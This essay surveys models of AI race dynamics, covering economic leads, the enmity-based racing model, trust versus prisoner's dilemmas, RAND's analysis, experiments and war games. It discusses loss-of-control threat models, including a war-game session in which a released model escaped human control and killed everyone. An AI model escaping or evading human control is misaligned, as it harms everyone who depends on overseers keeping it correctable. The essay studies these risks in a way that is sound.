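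Denial works much better without an intelligence explosion, because it slows both the leader's learning and its hardware purchases. During an intelligence explosion, the lead comes mainly from AI research itself. When even strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap in that case, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, but strong denial still prevented at most about a quarter of these gaps.

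Sytsma concludes that the timing of a policy may matter more than its strength. His results support this best when there is an intelligence explosion. Without one, strong denial worked almost equally well across a range of early start times, while strengthening a policy without changing its start time raised the success rate from 30 to 93 per cent. Those percentages come from only about 80 runs.

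The result for intelligence explosions is pessimistic partly because the policies are mild. Medium denial lowers the rate at which the technology gap compounds by 0.04 a year, but that rate can be as high as 0.5 in the simulations. A follower that could sabotage or shut down the leader's research might do better, but would also risk war.

A country with a fifth of the leader's income probably could not impose full-stack denial alone unless it controlled something the leader could not replace. Sytsma's experiment does not test today's best-known chip controls, in which the United States, the leader, restricts China. A closer match is Tom Davidson's advice to middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, he expects superintelligence to leave them far behind by default, and suggests that they use the United States' need for their help in beating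 China as leverage.

### Why the results are not probabilities

Sytsma chose ranges wide enough to explore many possibilities, and the shares depend on those ranges, so the figure of about 80 per cent is not the probability of a decisive economic advantage. The most important range, from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, is for the technology gap's effect on its own growth. At any positive value the gap adds to its own growth, so 62.5 per cent of the range assumes the intelligence explosion that accounts for most of the extreme results.

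Almost 80 per cent of runs with a self-reinforcing technology gap reached a hundredfold lead, compared with about 5 per cent of runs without one. More than half of the runs without one converged. The headline result therefore depends heavily on how likely an intelligence explosion is, which cannot be estimated from the model.

The upper limit of 0.50 is uncertain. Sytsma starts with an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, and assumes that automated research would quadruple that rate. He then assumes that half of the extra progress matters for the broader economy, and that a quarter of that half remains as a lead after rivals copy what they can. If only a twentieth remained, the limit would be about 0.1.

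Sytsma bases his ranges for the closing rates on earlier technologies, such as the spread of smartphones. He has no comparable evidence for how much a country learns by deploying AGI or how strongly better AI increases use, so he lets both vary from 0 to 1. At the midpoints of the ranges, without an intelligence explosion, the flywheel easily exceeds the threshold for the lead to grow (0.25 against about 0.03). With scarce hardware, it falls just short (about 0.026 against 0.028), so small changes in the assumptions could decide whether the lead grows.

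A growing lead may also be too small for the leader to dominate anyone. In more than a quarter of all runs, the lead reinforced itself but stayed below a hundredfold, and the leader in those runs was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. Such leads might become decisive over a longer period, but a lot that the model leaves out could happen in 20 years.

Some of those omissions favour divergence. The rates stay constant throughout each run, so a follower does not catch up faster when there is more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that such catching up could make the gap level off at a very large but finite size. The two sides do not trade goods, and outsiders cannot form an alliance against the leader. The leader also never starts behind in technology, deployment or hardware, whereas the United States has better AI models and chips than China but far fewer new industrial robots.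 A split lead like this might produce quite different results.

Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and does what its operators want. He considers a version in which people remain useful and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, though its timing would probably change. But he does not model loss of control. A country that wins the model's economic contest during an intelligence explosion might in reality lose control of its AI, so the leader may be least likely to benefit in the runs where its lead is largest.

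The model also leaves out armies. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can coerce anyone. If Fearon is right about deterrence, even a hundredfold income gap would mainly threaten countries that have no nuclear weapons or depend on the leader for essential supplies.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson reaches a related conclusion with a different argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In his account, growth accelerates because a country with AGI could use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output. In his simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the larger economy also grows faster.

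Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40 and grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year, with each growth rate rising in proportion to output. After ten years their outputs are about 150 and 67. After 15 years they are 600 and 100, and the larger economy's share of total output has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. In reality growth would slow as the economies approached physical limits, but by then the smaller one could be far behind.

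Size therefore matters in this argument, unlike in Sytsma's model, where a small lead can grow as surely as a large one. If the rest of the world trades freely, it acts as one economy, so a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. AI would have to produce that rise in a short time. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, and could try to outgrow the rest.

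No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. If a leader suddenly stopped trading, its output might fall to a third of its previous level. But if output in the rest of the world fell by the same proportion, the leader would keep its share of the world economy, and if its economy later doubled every year, it would soon make up the loss. It could also decouple gradually, or use the threat of decoupling to get better terms of trade.

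Davidson regards copying as the most serious obstacle. To get the most from its AI, an American company would sell it to businesses abroad, which have most of the world's workers and factories. The AI might show German workers how to use their existing machines to build advanced robots. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany, and other firms could study them. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid very profitable sales, against the wishes of its own companies. Davidson expects this only if the government or a group that had seized power made a determined effort, or if the United States and its allies did so to keep AGI from authoritarian countries.

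A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks other countries would copy the leader's products too slowly to catch up. If AI made the leader's economy advance a hundred times as fast, human engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a new product apart, and by then it would be obsolete. A six-month lead would be like 50 years of ordinary progress, and even a small country might outgrow the rest. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, so they could copy faster, and that companies with essential machines could demand a large share of the profits or wait and deal with a rival.

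They agreed that the leader could outgrow everyone else if it could build more than half of the world's useful factories and robots before others obtained comparable AI. They disagreed about whether physical industry could expand that fast. Reaching that share would be even harder for a single company. In one of Davidson's calculations, a company starting with $1 trillion of equipment would have to double it every month for nine months to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He had expected that soon after AGI, equipment would take about a year to double, though he later added that faster growth was more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software.

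A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim something nobody could later copy. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output could claim most of the solar system's resources and keep them after other countries had caught up in technology. This is a distant possibility, and it depends on whether other countries would let the leader do it.

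### How to tell which kind of lead it is

The size of a lead on one day is weak evidence of whether it will last. Sytsma suggests watching how fast deployment grows, how much income goes back into hardware, and how much developers learn from use. A government would also need to know whether rivals are getting faster or slower at copying the leader.

| What to measure | Sign that the lead feeds itself | Sign that it will close |
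|---|---|---|
| **AI research** | Better AI speeds up the leader's research much more than its rivals' | Rivals get a similar boost, or research runs into bottlenecks |
| **Learning from use** | Models improve most where the leader has the most customers | Developers with few customers keep up |
| **Hardware** | Income from AI pays for a growing share of the world's chips and data centres | Rivals expand their capacity at least as quickly |
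| **Copying** | Rivals take longer to match each advance | Rivals match each advance sooner |

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, propose a numerical test for whether AI progress accelerates by itself. It does if a 1 per cent improvement in the efficiency of AI methods leads, through better AI, to new improvements arriving more than 1 per cent faster. To meet this test, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9 per cent, and the figure has been rising.

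On that estimate, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but could become so fairly soon. The estimate relies on possibly inaccurate reports of how much AI helps engineers. Passing the test would not prove that the leader will keep its lead, because the test concerns the most advanced AI in general. If a rival's AI speeds up its research just as much, both developers accelerate. A steady lead in months would then not be reassuring, because the capability gap could still widen, as it does between the two developers in the toy calculation.

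An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI becomes very good at reducing the cost of one of them. The total cost can fall to about $50 million, but then progress stops until AI can improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts. They also warn that AI might improve rapidly at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at most other work, in which case a large lead in research might bring only a small lead in income.

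The projection that Anthropic cites for Huawei and Nvidia shows a widening gap in computing power, but American export controls are probably responsible for much of it. In Sytsma's terms, these controls are an outside push, and the gap might close if they ended. For the lead to reinforce itself, American income from AI would have to pay for the hardware that widens it. So far, investors have funded most of the leading companies' spending. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

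These signs do not yet point to a self-reinforcing economic lead, although AI research is moving in that direction. Governments would learn more from data that AI companies do not publish. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much computing power the companies use to run AI for their own research. They want companies to publish these figures, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. Without such data, a follower might recognise an intelligence explosion only from the income gap. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower's policies rarely worked by that point.

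## How fear of a rival's victory reduces caution

If an early lead in AGI could become permanent, a developer has a strong reason not to come second, and it can go faster by doing less safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this choice, which many later studies of AI races cite. The model also represents the fear of domination as a number that measures how bad the teams think a rival's victory would be.

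### How much safety the leader can afford

Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

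Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose there are two teams and both know exactly how capable each of them is. The follower can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than the leader's lead in capability. It has two options:

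- If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the leader's safety level. The follower's expected payoff is safety × (1 − enmity).
- If it undercuts the leader, it wins with a safety level just below the leader's safety minus the lead. That is also its expected payoff.

Undercutting is therefore worthwhile when safety − lead is greater than safety × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to safety × enmity > lead. To stay in front, the leader can afford at most:

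**safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1**

With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.2 | 80% |
| **0.4** | 0.5 | 50% |
| **0.2 or less** | 1 | 0% |

If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 at an enmity of 0.4, the follower could expect a payoff of 0.48 from accepting defeat and almost 0.6 from undercutting, so it would undercut. At a safety level of 0.5, both options are worth 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by undercutting.

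Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in this calculation the follower's enmity limits how cautious the leader can be. A leader that wants to be careful could take more precautions if its victory looked less threatening to its rival. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China, of non-interference and a share of the benefits, would help in this way if China believed it. Talk of an "eternal 1991" would make the leader's victory look more threatening.

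The model leaves out fear of the first developer, because each team values its own victory at the full 1. Suppose the follower distrusted anyone with that much power, including itself, and valued its own victory at only 0.8. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader could then choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.5, by the same comparison. Distrust of one's own side can therefore make a race safer. But it makes no difference at an enmity of 1, because the follower then prefers any chance of winning to letting the rival succeed.

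### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters relative to risk-taking. If µ is 2, the most capable team possible is ahead of the least capable by twice as much as any team can gain by abandoning safety. If µ is close to 0, risk-taking decides the race and the teams take no precautions.

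The paper works out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. It does this for three levels of knowledge. With µ at 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
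| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is least likely when the teams do not even know their own capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly behind knows how much safety it has to give up to win. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard it would be to build AI.

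Full knowledge is sometimes safer than partial knowledge. With two teams, a µ of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.2, the chance of disaster falls from 72 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 35 per cent when everything is public. When enmity is this low, even a small lead lets the leading team be careful, provided both teams can see the lead.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With the importance of skill (µ) set at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. In this case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

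Later work supports the general result that more competitors make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to cause catastrophe. Above a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

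Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. That would reduce the pressure to skimp on safety, but the merged team would have fewer rivals to restrain it. Someone who fears the first developer would see this as the opposite of Brockman's hope that many similar AI agents would keep one another in check.

The finding about knowledge is harder to apply today. Companies publish test results for the models they release, but often have better models in-house. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which rivals see a firm's internal progress only after a delay. In a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. This is compatible with the earlier result because the teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot make a deal,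 so they use what they know only to decide how hard to push. By contrast, a firm that will slow down only if its rivals do the same needs to see what they are doing.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Much of the argument about racing concerns which of two simple games it resembles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. The payoffs to one's own country might be:

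| What the two countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 3 | 10 |
| **Only one's own country races** | 4 | 2 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 1 |
| **Only the rival races** | 0 | 0 |

The games differ in what a country should do when its rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma it should race, because 4 is more than 3. In the trust dilemma it should hold back too, because 10 is more than 2. If the rival races, racing is better in both games. The trust dilemma therefore has two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race. (The numbers for it are Katzke and Futerman's, although their table fits their description only if the second number in each cell belongs to the row player.)

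In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs, a country gets 3 whether it races alone or both sides hold back. If racing alone were worth any less, their prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman argue that building superintelligence first is worth much less than it appears, because even a country that races alone risks war, loss of control and the collapse of checks on power at home. A government that understood this would not want superintelligence if nobody else was building it, and would race only out of fear that its rival was racing.

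This affects how much trust an agreement needs. With the payoffs in the table, a country that expects its rival to hold back with probability *q* gets 10*q* on average by holding back and 1 + *q* by racing, so holding back is better if *q* is above about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above 50 per cent. The 10 is only an illustration, but the example shows why Katzke and Futerman think states could rely on imperfect inspections. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect trust would not be enough, because each country would still do better by racing when the other held back.

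Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could choose to race despite a serious risk of extinction. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. It considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction, so its enmity is 1. Building then carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, while waiting carries a 20 per cent risk of an outcome it considers equally bad, so it builds. If it thought the chance of China building one was below 10 per cent, it would wait.

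When scientists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Few governments are likely to reason like this. Rendall and colleagues think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### The objection that rulers and citizens want different things

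In the trust dilemma, each state is a single player that suffers from all three dangers. But the collapse of checks on power endangers citizens, and an ambitious ruler might welcome it. If the chance of escaping each danger is 80 per cent, citizens have about an even chance of escaping all three. A ruler who worries only about war and loss of control has a 64 per cent chance of escaping both, and gets more power if things go well. Mutual restraint could then be best for the citizens of both countries even though each ruler would prefer to race alone.

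Company leaders may also gain more from a race than the public does, since their shareholders receive much of the profit and everyone else shares the risk. The public seems to want a slower pace. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, cites a Pew survey from that February in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. The author used an AI agent to collect the polling figures, which measure opinion about AI in general, not what Americans would choose if they expected China to carry on.

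This objection weakens the claim that rational states would avoid a race, but it does not show that every race is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a dictator can die in a nuclear war or lose control of an AI system. If these dangers are large enough, a selfish ruler would also prefer mutual restraint. The incentive to race is strongest when rulers think both dangers are small.

### Does a shared danger cancel out?

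*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a different reason to doubt that danger will stop a race. If the damage from a disaster is the same for both countries whoever causes it, it cancels out when each country compares its options, leaving only the difference between winning and losing. The paper calls this the "suicide region", in which countries race even though they know the technology is unsafe.

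A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing might each accept a 50 per cent chance of disaster from AGI, even though no company would build an ordinary product with the same chance of exploding. Its reason is that everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize.

The argument is convincing if the rival is certain to build AGI anyway, because one country's restraint would then do little to prevent a disaster. But if both countries might hold back, the harm from a disaster no longer cancels out, because neither suffers it if neither builds AGI. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on that possibility. The "suicide region" therefore describes how countries behave once they have stopped trusting each other, and gives less reason to think that they can never begin to trust each other.

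*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion with a "rivalry coefficient", which plays much the same role as enmity. A country's security equals its own AI capability minus the coefficient times its rival's capability. Safety work slows capability growth, so each country does as little of it as possible. The formula leaves out the risk of disaster, on the grounds that defeat is an immediate risk and misalignment a future one. Each country therefore gains by speeding up, no matter what the other does, so the prisoner's dilemma follows directly from the choice of formula.

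### RAND's neutral model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, do not assume either game in advance. In their model for RAND, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. Four quantities determine what happens:

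- **A** is the value of being first.
- **B** is the value of being second, including what a country gains by adopting the other's AGI.
- **x** is the chance that a country at the baseline pace is first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- **c** is the cost to both countries if either accelerates. It covers risks such as uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction and war.

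Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The expected gain is (0.5 − x) × (A − B), and the loss from accelerating is c. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If the loss is larger, the game has the same structure as the trust dilemma, and Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × 8, or 2. The payoffs to one's own country are then:

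| What the two countries do | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep to the baseline** | 6 | 6 |
| **Only one's own country accelerates** | 7 | 5 |
| **Both accelerate** | 5 | 3 |
| **Only the rival accelerates** | 3 | 1 |

If the danger subtracts 1 from a country's payoff, the country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. If it subtracts 3, the country prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too. Which game applies therefore depends on the size of the prize and the danger. Aschenbrenner expects a huge gap between first and second place. If Ding is right that wide adoption matters more than invention, the gap is small and even a modest danger makes restraint stable.

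Even at a cost of 3, a country should accelerate if its rival does. In the model, both countries bear the full cost as soon as one accelerates, even if the careful country gets to AGI first. One country's caution therefore protects neither of them, and the cost cancels out of the decision, as it does in the "suicide region". If AGI built by a careful winner were safe, a country in this example should hold back against an accelerating rival, provided the cost was above 8. That is very high compared with a prize of 10, but people who expect uncontrolled AGI to kill everyone would put the cost higher still.

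Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability *p*, in which case the countries receive ordinary returns from their AI. With the figures above and a cost of 1, the temptation to accelerate is worth 1. To outweigh this, a country that keeps to the baseline needs to earn about 0.11 more per round than it would by accelerating alone if *p* is 0.9, and 1 more if *p* is 0.5. Restraint is therefore easier while AGI seems far away. But the temptation is stronger if faster development also brings better products and higher profits in the meantime.

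Each country can also keep to the baseline while threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. In the model, this threat can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and mutual restraint brings better interim returns than mutual acceleration. The threat works less well as AGI gets closer, because a country that reaches AGI first may no longer have to fear punishment.

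The report concludes that the United States and China will keep accelerating as long as both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. If both came to believe the risks were larger, they would have a reason to cooperate, but each would still need to know that the other believed this and be able to check what the other was doing. The report does not estimate A, B, x or c, so it does not establish which game the two countries are in now.

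### What the models leave out

In the 2013 model, safety is purely a disadvantage to the team that provides it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objects that a team may need some kinds of safety to make its AI work at all. An army would not want a drone swarm that ignored orders, for example. Accidents can also slow a developer down. Abraham and colleagues mention that accidents could provoke a public backlash, which would reduce the advantage of accelerating. These considerations make a race less reckless than it is in the model, but they apply mainly to failures that show up early. A developer has less commercial reason to prevent a failure that appears only once the system is very powerful.

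Disagreement about the risks may matter more. The countries in RAND's analysis agree about them, whereas Rendall and colleagues expect that even people trying to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. If ten developers each estimate the danger honestly, the one with the lowest estimate has the most reason to go ahead, and that estimate may well be too low. A race can then end in disaster even though none of them meant to take a large risk.

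The models also mostly leave out how governments and companies interact. No government oversees the teams in Armstrong's model or the firms in Bueno de Mesquita's, while the countries in RAND's model decide what their companies do. Abraham and colleagues list other omissions, including the advantage of coming second and copying, and races with more than two participants. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, continues RAND's work by treating the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China.

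Fear of a rival is only one reason for too little caution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the contest between developers from two other causes, impatience for the benefits and the fact that much of the harm would fall on other people. A company with no rivals could still be reckless for those two reasons, and reducing enmity would not remove them.

### What people do in experiments and games

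In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, who played a simple race game in pairs as competing companies. In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, and players who tied shared the prize.

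Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings from it. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The two main predictions failed. People did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

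Among the other patterns Fernández Domingos and Han looked for, the clearest was that people tended to respond to an unsafe move with one of their own. For players who were tied and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 80 per cent. The result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being further ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, being ahead was estimated to make unsafe choices slightly more likely.

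This is modest evidence that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another. The researchers found the pattern only after their planned tests failed, and they warn that it does not prove cause and effect. All the pairs faced the same competition, so the experiment cannot show what happens when hostility increases. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so nobody had to weigh a rival's victory against a disaster for both.

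Strategy games come closer to the real situation but offer less control. In *Intelligence Rising*, the war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund, without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then works out the results, using each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, or almost 200 hours of play.

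"Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics" reports that AI races were destabilising in its simulation games and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold. Cybersecurity was another recurring theme, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one session of a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which, according to the moderator, made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. On the turn when human-level AI came within reach, no team spent anything on safety research. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human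 control and eventually killed everyone.

These games show that informed people can persuade themselves to race, even when they are in the same room and could agree to stop. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their lessons on the recollections of three facilitators, and they designed the game mainly for teaching. TIME notes that the game's creators believe powerful AI will arrive soon and is very likely to be dangerous, and that they built this belief into the rules. The games are therefore better evidence of how players treat one another than of how likely a catastrophe is.

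The US government has run similar exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began a series of meetings at which officials played out American and Chinese moves in an AI race. The details are classified. Sullivan came to think that the darker view of AI risk could be correct, and that winning the race would be worthless without safety.

The Trump administration has drawn a different conclusion. Vice-President J.D. Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, warned that China would win if the United States hobbled itself with unnecessary regulation. Dean Ball, who worked on the administration's AI Action Plan, told TIME that most of his colleagues thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was overblown. These officials may see a large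 benefit in being first and little harm in accelerating. In RAND's terms, they would then behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true harm were great enough to make it a trust dilemma.

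## Which outcome would be worse, and how the comparison is made

A country considering a race to AGI has to weigh three bad outcomes: a rival might dominate everyone else, the first AGI developer on its own side might seize power, or nobody might be able to control the AI. Racing should make a rival's domination less likely, but it probably increases the other two risks. The enmity parameter in Armstrong's model compares a rival's victory with a disaster, but the model doesn't include a seizure of power at home.

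To include all three outcomes, we can give each one a badness score as well as a probability. Racing then reduces the expected harm if:

**fall in chance of rival domination × its badness > (rise in chance of loss of control × its badness) + (rise in chance of a seizure of power at home × its badness)**

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose racing changes the chances as follows. These numbers are invented and only show how the comparison works.

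| Outcome | Without racing | With racing |
|---|---|---|
| **A rival dominates** | 30% | 15% |
| **Nobody controls the AI** | 10% | 20% |
| **The country's own pioneer seizes power** | 5% | 10% |

The chances add up to 45 per cent in both columns, so racing changes how likely each bad outcome is but not the overall chance of one. If all three outcomes are equally bad, racing leaves expected harm unchanged. If loss of control and a seizure of power at home each score 100 for badness, racing reduces expected harm only if a rival's domination scores more than 100. If it scores 150, racing prevents 22.5 points of expected harm and adds 15, but if it scores 50, racing prevents 7.5 and still adds 15.

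The next table assumes that foreign and domestic tyranny are equally bad and that loss of control scores 100. Each row after the first changes one number in the example.

| Change to the example | Score at which tyranny is bad enough for racing to break even |
|---|---|
| **No change** | 100 |
| **Racing raises loss of control only to 12%** | 20 |
| **Racing raises loss of control to 30%** | 200 |
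| **Racing cuts rival domination only to 25%** | Racing never pays |

In the last case, racing makes foreign domination 5 percentage points less likely and domestic tyranny 5 points more likely. The total chance of tyranny stays the same while the chance of losing control doubles, so racing is the worse choice however bad tyranny is. This case could arise if the rival sped up in response.

The comparison depends on how much racing changes each risk, not on how large each risk is overall. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 50 per cent with racing could still favour racing if they put it at 49 per cent without. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, ranging from zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to more than 95 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject). A government cannot decide whether to race from these estimates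 alone, because they do not separate the risk that racing adds from the risk that exists anyway.

The example also leaves out war. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the shifts in power it causes, as a cause of war. This is a reason against racing if racing makes the shift more sudden, but a country that holds back while its rival pulls ahead also faces a shift in power.

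The example is also limited because it has only two options. An enforceable agreement not to build superintelligence might reduce all three risks, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) proposes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. If someone thinks humans will almost certainly lose control whether or not their own country races, this calculation gives them little reason to oppose racing, but they still have a very strong reason to want an agreement.

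### Competition and caution

People rarely do this calculation explicitly. They are more likely to start from the outcome they fear most. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two such starting points in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes. People who use the "competition" frame care most about which governments, companies and people are in the lead when transformative AI arrives, while those who use the "caution" frame care most about whether developers build it carefully or in a rush.

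Karnofsky ranks four ways the transition could go. The worst is misaligned AI, which pursues goals of its own. The second worst is a hostile scramble between countries or coalitions that already have advanced technology, which could leave one person in permanent control. A negotiated settlement would be better, and the best outcome would be enough cooperation to put off every irreversible step while people decided what future they wanted. He therefore ranks misaligned AI as worse than tyranny, but in a footnote he allows for exceptions, such as a struggle that gives power to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

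Karnofsky worries that people will overrate competition. Helping the good side beat the bad side is more stirring than helping everyone avoid an impersonal accident, and speeding up a favoured country or company can also be exciting and lucrative. People also tend to be too sure which side is good, and a frightening rival is easier to imagine than a misaligned machine. He therefore expects people to exaggerate how bad a rival's victory would be and to underestimate how much racing adds to the other risks.

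These are good reasons to check one's estimates, but they don't show how far to adjust them. People who have spent their careers on the dangers of AI may have the opposite bias. Karnofsky takes both frames seriously and is unsure which is more useful. He also points out that someone who favors the caution frame may want to move fast now, if it would give one country a clear enough lead to slow down later.

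### How beliefs about control decide the answer

Karnofsky thinks much depends on how hard it is to build AI that does not pursue goals of its own. He cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that AI pursuing its own goals would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5 per cent to above 95 per cent. If specialists disagree this much, a government can find experts to support almost any estimate it wants.

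Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, each of which almost completes the calculation by itself:

- **Dominance:** The first superintelligence makes its owner supreme. Racing then adds little risk of losing control, and a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, so racing looks necessary.
- **Extinction:** Superintelligence will probably arrive before anyone can control it. The loss-of-control term then outweighs the others, so racing looks senseless.
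- **Replacement:** AI takes over much human work but neither makes one power supreme nor ends civilisation. All three terms are then small.

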